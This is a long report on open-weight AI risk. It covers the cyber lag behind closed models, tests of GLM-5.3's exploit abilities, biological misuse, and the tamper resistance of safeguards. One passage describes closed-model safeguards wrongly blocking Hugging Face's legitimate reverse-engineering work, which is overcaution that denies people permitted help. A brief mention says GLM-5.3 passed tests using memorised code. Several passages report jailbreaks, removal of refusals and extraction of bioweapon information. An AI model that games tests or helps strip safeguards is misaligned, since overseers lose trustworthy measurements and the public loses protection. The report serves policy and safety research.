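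The average is more reliable than a comparison for any single model. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, runs from 148 to 159 points. Both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6, fall within this range. A reader therefore can't tell from the range alone whether Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind or level.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber skills separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek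 V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves. In a simulated company network with about 20 computers, a model had to complete up to 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time, so DeepSeek lagged the best closed models by more than seven months on this test. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on and can't always tell whether a model lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

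The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar conclusions. It found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a closed model from six months earlier, and in cyber skills to one from four months earlier. In May, CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. DeepSeek's model could therefore be five or eight months behind, depending on the test, so a government that plans around one estimate should know which test produced it.

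Epoch's overall gap widened slightly while AISI's cyber gap narrowed, perhaps because open-weight developers have chosen to concentrate on cyber skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. If that is the reason, the lag in a given field depends partly on which skills a few Chinese companies decide to train, and it could shrink quickly in a field they have neglected so far.

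Tests can also make a model look better than it is. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorised from training. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorisation doesn't necessarily distort the gap between open and closed models, but it does make the scores a poor guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar software.

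The lag also doesn't account for improvements people can make to a model after its release. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training the model underlying GLM-5.2. Z.ai reports that this raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning security flaws into working attacks, from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another organisation with enough skill and computing power could have attempted something similar. A model that looks safe to publish may become more dangerous as training methods improve.

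### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on sale. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The aim was to let defenders find and fix security flaws before attackers had a similar tool. On 23 April OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, so the selected defenders had only about two weeks before other customers could buy access to a broadly similar model, subject to OpenAI's safeguards.

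Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and sold access immediately, but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was about 20 weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic later ran both models on ExploitBench, which covers one component of the Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. The open-weight model had nearly caught up on that test.

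The 20 weeks gave Glasswing's partners time to search their software for flaws, but maintainers still have to confirm each flaw, then write and test a repair, and every user has to install the new version. A small hospital outside the programme would benefit only after a supplier sent it an update and its staff installed it. In April, Chmura expected attacks on known but unrepaired flaws to increase over the following months.

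Defenders still seemed to have much to fix in August. My Big Plunge reports that Z.ai, working with Chinese security teams, counted 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and rated 1,097 of them medium or high in severity. Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws when it announced GLM-5.3. It was keeping most of the others secret while it notified the projects, which is normal practice, and some projects may already have fixed theirs. These are the company's own numbers, and they cover only the projects it searched. Even so, four months of privileged access had clearly not been enough for defenders to rid widely used software of the flaws that such models can find. Z.ai's further two weeks could help it test safeguards but were too short for volunteers across hundreds of projects to repair everything.

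### What are a few months worth?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if nonproliferation can delay the spread of capable models by only a few months, governments should put resilience first. They still think testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time, and they call chip controls a modest intervention, though a weak way to keep dangerous abilities from the public. A 2026 column in Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

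AISI is more positive about the same few months. It describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, because a programme such as Glasswing uses the delay to build resilience.

The value of four months also depends on how quickly each defence can improve. A browser maker can release several updates in that time. A hospital that has to check each update against its medical equipment may install only one, and a power company with old control systems may need years to replace them. Doubling the lag to eight months would help the hospital considerably but would make very little difference to the power company.

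Supporters of chip controls think they could provide those extra months. FDD argues that stricter controls would slow China's progress, and the House Select Committee thinks the United States has not fully used its advantage. In an August 2026 article, Just Security accepts that controls may buy time but doubts they can succeed as a general approach while developers around the world share and adapt open models. The measured lag can't settle the disagreement, because a gap of only a few months might mean that the controls have failed or that there would be no gap without them.

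Licensing and bans on publishing weights might delay the spread of capable models by more months than chip controls would if the leading countries cooperated, but they would also take new open models away from the defenders and researchers who rely on them.

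## Do open models help attackers or defenders more?

A dangerous capability that spreads within months may still do little damage if it helps defenders more than attackers. The offence-defence balance describes which side a widely available capability helps more, and Narayanan and Kapoor's views on misuse depend on it. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they accept in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this slowness wouldn't hold back attackers, who don't need to retrain a workforce before causing harm.

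Publishing a model's weights changes the balance between attackers and defenders only through what it adds to the tools each side already has. The risk it adds beyond what those tools already allow is called marginal risk. A large bank with access to a closed model such as Mythos Preview gains little from an open-weight model of similar skill. A criminal whose account Anthropic has closed gains a lot, and so does a volunteer who maintains a popular program but wasn't invited to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for defenders.

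The balance between attackers and defenders may also differ by field. A software company can fix a flaw by sending every user an update, but there is no comparably easy way to make people immune to a virus.

### The case for defenders

Attackers and defenders do much the same work when they search a program for flaws. If the defender finds and repairs a flaw first, the attacker cannot use it against anyone who installs the repair. Defenders also have an advantage because they usually have the source code and a test copy of the system, while an outsider may have only the finished product. They can also search a program before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it.

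These advantages help explain why free fuzzers, Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent, became mainly defensive tools. Language models have already helped defenders in the same way. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai made similar claims for GLM-5.3, and SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that some of the flaws were about 40 years old. If software contains a limited number of flaws that models can find, defenders might eventually repair nearly all of them. But programmers keep writing new code, and each better model may find flaws that the previous one missed.

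More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in the July 2026 industry letter that open models help defenders more. CBS News quotes their argument that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers "so they can detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". Nvidia sells the processors that run open models, so it profits when more organisations run their own. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied that he agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants testing before release to settle the question.

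Defenders do need capable models, but a closed developer could supply them without publishing the weights.

### How Hugging Face investigated its break-in

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help with reverse engineering (taking software apart to see what it does). According to CBS News, safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable, misclassified the work as an attempt to build an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

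Better filters might not have solved the problem. An investigator and an attacker can give a chatbot the same malicious code and ask the same question, so a filter can't tell them apart from the text alone. A closed developer has to choose between loose filters that help some criminals and strict filters that turn away some victims. A victim with an open-weight model can investigate without having to persuade anyone of its good intentions.

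A closed developer can also check who its customers are and give trusted ones a less restricted model. OpenAI made its model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). This works well for organisations that apply before they need help, but one that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply.

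Hugging Face was unusually well placed to use open models, since its business is distributing them and its staff know how to run them. A hospital in the same position would probably call a security company, which could have arranged trusted access to closed models beforehand. The case is good evidence that open models can matter in an emergency, but it doesn't show how many other victims could use them.

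### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

The best evidence on what attackers gain comes from tests of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August 2026. CAISI released an assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic released its own on 29 September. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that the company was then considering selling shares to the public. However, Anthropic said its findings on the model's abilities broadly matched CAISI's, which makes them harder to dismiss as marketing.

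Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments. It first used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses only security flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, meaning a working attack, in 12 per cent of its attempts and had six fewer successes than Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the two models performed about equally well.

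Anthropic's second test used 100 randomly selected tasks from its own collection and counted how often a model took full control of a program. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. So did GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Kumari. Four successes are too few to measure GLM-5.3's ability precisely, and its lead over the models that scored zero may be partly luck, so the test is more useful as support for the ExploitBench result than on its own.

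Anthropic also asked security researchers to work with the models. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. Over a day, this took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from public information about two known flaws. The model worked for eight hours, cost $20.40, and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention.

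These figures show how much time a researcher can save, but a beginner might not know what to ask for, or might miss the model's mistakes. The $20.40 is also what Z.ai charges on its own service, where the company could spot a malicious customer and close the account. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the model on other machines, and Tom's Hardware points out that the full GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. Organised criminals could probably afford this, but many teenagers couldn't.

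Irregular, the security company that found GLM-5.3 relying on memorised code, also tested whether it could carry out longer attacks. In 13 scenarios based on real incidents, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete a series of dependent steps, and recover when something failed. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's strongest result so far for an open-weight model. Counting a single success is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates what the model can do against a target whose staff watch for intruders, since a failed attempt may give the attacker away.

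### How far ahead are the closed models?

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and better models had appeared since. According to Kumari, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Barry gives a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Irregular's results also point to a wide gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

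A few months can make a large difference in cyber capabilities. The British and American testing centres jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench's 41 flaws, the leading American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In the simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2, the American models on average reached step 28.5 of 32 and Kimi K3 reached step 17, but Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

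The American models succeeded on about half the flaws, compared with 12 per cent for GLM-5.3. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic and the government centres may have set up the test differently. If they used similar methods, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the model that caused alarm in April but was still well behind the best models of July.

UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 an ExploitBench score of 32 per cent even though it never reached the final stage, so the score must include credit for partial progress. The 54.4 per cent that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 therefore doesn't mean that more than half its attacks worked. Anthropic's 12 per cent counts only complete exploits and is a better guide to what an attacker could use.

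The American models' lead may matter less to criminals than it appears. UK AISI and CAISI measured these models' full ability by switching off their safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. CAISI's later comparison with GLM-5.3 included American models that only vetted users can get. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and users can weaken its refusals. A criminal might therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses.

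Defenders with trusted access can use the stronger closed models, so they keep an advantage over attackers who have only GLM-5.3. An organisation without such access can also download GLM-5.3, but its model is then no better than its attackers'. Whether this makes it safer depends on how well it can use the model and how quickly it can fix the vulnerabilities the model finds.

### Finding flaws is different from exploiting them

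Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with fuzzers is more convincing for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Both sides need to find flaws, but attackers have much more use for a finished exploit. Defenders sometimes build one, perhaps to prove that a flaw is serious or to decide which flaws to repair first, but they can often repair a flaw without one.

A fuzzer usually reports that a program has crashed, and a person then has to work out why. Turning the crash into a reliable attack has traditionally taken an expert, and the shortage of such experts protected many systems. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 did much of this work as well. A freely available model like it therefore removes an obstacle for attackers that free fuzzers left in place.

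Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without such advanced models. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, claimed that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. If these claims are right, an open-weight model adds little risk by finding flaws, though it could still add a good deal by making them easy to exploit.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while. They argue that defenders can recover if governments invest in them. Even if they are right, there could be several bad years first.

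### Who installs the repairs?

A software patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can put everyone else in more danger because attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version. Suppose a company publishes a patch on 1 March and attackers need four weeks to build an exploit from it. A business that installs the patch after two weeks is safe from the exploit, while a hospital that waits until 1 June is vulnerable for about two months. If an AI model lets the attackers finish in one day, the business is vulnerable for nearly two weeks and the hospital for three months.

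Anthropic's session with GLM-5.3-Flash suggests that the faster version of this example is realistic, at least for some flaws, because the model needed only eight hours and public information. The problem also grows as defenders find and repair more flaws, because each repair gives attackers another chance against people who haven't installed it. A repair can therefore make customers who are slow to update less safe until they install it.

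Governments and analysts had expected this. Chmura's April forecast included a higher risk of large service disruptions and data breaches in critical infrastructure. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes the warning as a sign that these agencies no longer think governments can restrict the most powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

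Badly defended schools, hospitals and utilities are also among the slowest to update, partly because some can't turn off a system for maintenance without interrupting an essential service. The machines that control physical equipment are often in a worse state than the office computers. Gallagher, a commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert*, expects open-weight models to do the most harm to such equipment, including old security cameras, door controls, and heating and ventilation systems. Owners seldom update these devices, partly because they often don't know exactly which ones they have.

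The balance therefore depends on the target. An open model may make a browser safer but leave a water company worse off, because attackers can use the model immediately, while the company benefits only after replacing old equipment. For now, open models with GLM-5.3's abilities probably help attackers more than defenders when systems are badly maintained, even if they also help make well-maintained software safer.

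Governments could shift this balance without restricting any model. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call for AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses as well as technology companies. They also propose paying people who report flaws in a wider range of products. A cheap open model could lower the cost of testing, but it wouldn't cover the cost of repairs, such as sending an engineer to replace a controller at a pumping station.

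Moving more services to large cloud providers could also help. A school whose email runs on a provider's servers gets the provider's security fixes automatically. But this would make more schools depend on a few companies, and supporters of open models want to reduce that kind of dependence.

### What have criminals done with open models?

Records of real crimes would be better evidence than laboratory tests, but they are much easier to collect for closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites two Anthropic reports of people using its models to carry out much of an attack, including what the company called the first AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. Anthropic could write these reports because the attackers were using its service.

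Attackers have used an open-weight model in at least one well-known case. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands on infected computers. The malware reached the model through an online service, whose operator could in principle have noticed and blocked it. If the attackers had run the model on their own machines, investigators might never have learned which model they used. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that open models do little harm.

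Saxe thinks open models could help criminals even without giving them new exploits. Criminal groups already buy access to victims' networks from brokers, trade tools in online marketplaces and use established ways to move money. No single task holds most of them back, so a model that helps a little with every task could help them more than one that is very good at finding flaws. One person might supervise several AI agents as they break into different networks, and no outside company could see what the agents were doing.

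If Saxe is right, repairing software would stop only part of the harm, because a thief who buys a stolen password doesn't need an exploit. Defenders would also need better ways to check who is logging in, backups that an intruder can't delete, and police who can follow the money. Open models might save defenders work too, for example by reading security alerts in a town hall with one IT employee. But the town hall has to set up the model and trust it with a real network, while a criminal can tolerate many mistakes. Saxe is describing what could happen, and it remains unclear how much criminals have changed their methods.

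### Why biology may be different

Amodei expects the balance to be worse for defenders in biology. In his July post for Anthropic, he worries that sufficiently capable models could let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that can start a pandemic. Defence would take years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

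Defenders gain less from an AI model when their slowest work happens in factories and clinics. Companies had candidate Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of learning the virus's genetic sequence. Regulators authorised the first ones before the end of 2020, after researchers had tested them on tens of thousands of people. Factories also had to produce billions of doses, and health services had to give them out. An AI model might speed up the design of a vaccine, but design was already the fast part.

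Narayanan and Kapoor think an attack would also be slow, because it takes materials, equipment and tacit know-how as well as information. Tacit know-how is practical skill that people learn in the laboratory and struggle to put into words, such as recognising that a culture looks unhealthy before a test confirms it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they want governments to track materials, screen DNA orders and use AI to judge whether a new compound is risky. These defences would also help against an attacker who never used AI.

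The disagreement is partly about materials. Amodei expects future models to help attackers use widely available materials, in which case tracking dangerous ones would catch fewer attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think enough obstacles will remain for governments to control. The disagreement is also about whether a model can replace practical skill. If know-how is the main obstacle, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, a model that can coach a beginner through laboratory work would remove much of the protection they are counting on.

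A convincing answer from a model doesn't prove that a person without training could follow it. In 2026 Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, got Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous information about biological weapons, according to CBS News. The result is good evidence about the model's safeguards but much weaker evidence about whether untrained people could use the information. Testing that requires watching people work in a laboratory.

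### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues published such an experiment in February 2026. They recruited 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, and randomly allowed some to use language models while the others had only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI might already be more skilled or determined than people who don't.

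The models made no clear difference to the main result. About four people (5.2 per cent) in the language-model group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since most people failed even with a model that could answer their questions.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models, because so few people in either group finished. The language-model group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although these differences were small enough to be due to chance. A model might help people get further even if few of them finish.

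The trial's other main limit is that it used models from mid-2025. Open-weight models generally reach the level of the best closed ones several months later, so the result may be a fair guide to the open models of early 2026. It is a much less reliable guide to those of late 2026, which may be better at helping with practical work. The trial also did not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual lab skills and might need advice on only one difficult step.

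The lack of a record of misuse is also more serious in biology than in cyber security. Anthropic noticed the Claude accounts it banned over biological weapons because it could see their conversations. Someone doing the same work with a privately run open-weight model might not attract attention until they ordered suspicious DNA or equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor's physical checks therefore become more valuable as open models improve, but there are also fewer chances to catch a mistake in those checks.

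Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor all want more testing, but for different purposes. Amodei wants developers to test sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for biological risk before release. Narayanan and Kapoor want trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that governments can find gaps in their defences. One experiment could serve both purposes. If the experts succeeded, Narayanan and Kapoor would first want governments to close the gaps the experts had used. Amodei would probably want the developer to withhold the weights, since nobody can recall them after release if governments need more time.

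## Can safeguards survive once the weights are public?

If a developer could build safeguards that stay in every copy of a model, it wouldn't have to choose between withholding a capable model and publishing a dangerous one. Most safeguards on today's closed models wouldn't stay with a copy, because filters, monitoring and account bans work on the developer's computers, outside the weights. Some developers publish filters for people to run alongside their open models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists examples from Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia. A school might install such a filter to protect its pupils, but a criminal can leave it out.

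A closed developer can also withdraw a faulty update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outside testers found that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn a faulty version of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

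Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are released with the model, but anyone able to retrain it a little can undo them. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes an enormous amount of text. It learns to refuse in a much shorter stage afterwards, which leaves most of that knowledge in place and available to anyone who undoes the refusals.

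Modified versions of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed appeared within days of its release. Many attackers wouldn't have needed them, because Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai could therefore have made casual misuse harder, even if it couldn't have stopped a skilled attacker from retraining the model.

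People can also weaken refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own harmless documents may end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests, and may not notice unless it repeats the safety tests.

### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo by adding training after a model has learned the dangerous material. One method, circuit breaking, teaches the model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. Another, unlearning, tries to erase the knowledge. Other methods simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them.

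These methods have held up poorly. *Open Technical Problems* reports that inventors often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack them, even the best defences fail within several hundred training steps, each a small correction to the weights. The inventors may have tested only the attacks they had in mind. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

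Even several thousand steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that raised the cost from $20 to $40 would deter very few people. A better defence would have to make the attack require something scarce, such as expert knowledge.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A model can't reveal knowledge that it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered the training data to remove biology documents that might help someone make a weapon, then compared the resulting models with one trained on all the data.

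A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

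O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with questions about subjects close to biological weapons, because testing actual weapons knowledge would have been dangerous. They first had to fix the test, because a model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice version by always picking the longest answer. On a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

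The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking.

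This is the best result so far for any safeguard on open weights, but 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle by itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and someone who can rent those for a day can probably do so for a week. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The scientists who built the relatively harmless collection used in this attack reported spending more than $200,000 on it and its tests. A collection of dangerous instructions would require rarer expertise, so filtering probably protects better against a lone amateur than against a government laboratory.

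Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well on biology, possibly because the same facts appear in many documents and a model can still learn them from the half that remains. But a stricter filter removes more harmless science, which makes the model less useful to biologists.

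Hacking is harder to filter out of pretraining text than virology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can't recognise a security flaw will also write less secure software. Developers may also teach hacking skills after pretraining, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and filtering the pretraining text can't prevent that.

### What a filtered model can look up

A model that never learned a fact may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each with a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer, and the models performed well. Circuit breaking made them worse at using the summaries, but every defence failed when the researchers combined supplied text with retraining.

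This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. A filtered model might find a paper, read it and explain it to a beginner. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the beginner could have run the same search, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is in a single abstract, as it was in their test. It is less convincing when someone has to find twenty papers, notice that two of them disagree and work out which method suits the available equipment.

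A model that lacks the filtered knowledge might be worse at that kind of search, just as an untrained person often doesn't know which terms to look for. *Open Technical Problems* describes this as plausible but reports no known direct test in large models. Such a test would help show whether filtering still protects anyone once a model can use a search engine. If a filtered model searches nearly as well as one with expert knowledge, governments would have to rely more on controlling materials and screening DNA orders.

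### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also stops a model from helping legitimate virologists, and training a second model for them would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried to produce both versions in a single training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, an American technology company, and they collaborated with researchers at Anthropic.

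A method called GRAM adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights, so most of the specialised knowledge should collect in the module. A developer could keep the complete model for approved laboratories and publish the weights of a copy with the module deleted.

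In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Switching each module on or off gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering had, with almost no loss of general ability. The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size.

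GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject. A filter misses unlabelled text about virology, so the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, much of this learning seems to happen in the virology module, because that module has already specialised in the subject. After the researchers deleted the modules, the model predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. The filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through. No developer can label trillions of words perfectly, so this could be an advantage in practice.

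The attack on GRAM was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues retrained the model on about half a million tokens for each removed subject, roughly 1/600 as much text, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also measured how well the model predicts text rather than what it can do. A model that becomes worse at predicting cybersecurity papers might still be able to break into a computer.

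Their largest model was also tiny by current standards; Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 560 times as many weights. Nobody knows yet whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and may never. Amodei was more hopeful in his July 2026 post for Anthropic, where he called modular training a potentially promising way to make open models safer.

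Developers would find the idea easier to adopt if it worked on models they had already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to do this for models built as a mixture of experts, in which only a few groups of weights (the experts) handle each piece of text. The developer adds new experts, moves the dangerous knowledge into them and removes them before release. The developer then uses a light form of unlearning to clean up what remains in the other weights. This step calls for caution because attackers have often reversed unlearning.

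### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can also test how dangerous its model might become before publishing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training private copies to comply with harmful requests and to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

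According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for serious danger. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

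OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model stayed below High. It was generally weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below High. In biology it scored slightly higher than other open models on some tests, but on most of them an existing open model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the other models the same dangerous training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

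This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful questions, since a serious attacker won't use that version. But comparing each model with those already available could let the danger grow. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last. Every release would look acceptable by comparison, though the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold.

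OpenAI also set its own threshold and made the final decision, although SecureBio, a non-profit, ran some of the biology tests. Transformer criticises the lack of outside oversight and says that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

### Why developers invest so little

*Open Technical Problems* reviewed developers' reports on the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, choosing one model or family from each of ten organisations. Six of the ten described some selection of training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training to resist modification, and only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered model. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't check what isn't described.

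Private companies have little incentive to do this research, according to *Open Technical Problems*. The work is expensive, even a successful safeguard will resist only limited tampering, and the benefits go mostly to other people. If Alibaba filtered virology out of its next Qwen model, it would pay for the work and might lose customers in medicine, and the people it protected would not know it had protected them.

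A careful developer also can't protect the public alone, because attackers can choose the least protected model. If Qwen's developers filtered information about dangerous viruses out of its training data but the developers of an equally capable rival didn't, an attacker would download the rival. The filter would still prevent some accidental or casual misuse, and it would become more valuable if other developers copied it. Public funding could make copying cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues have already published their models and filtering code, though they withheld the documents they removed.

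### Removing knowledge doesn't make a model controllable

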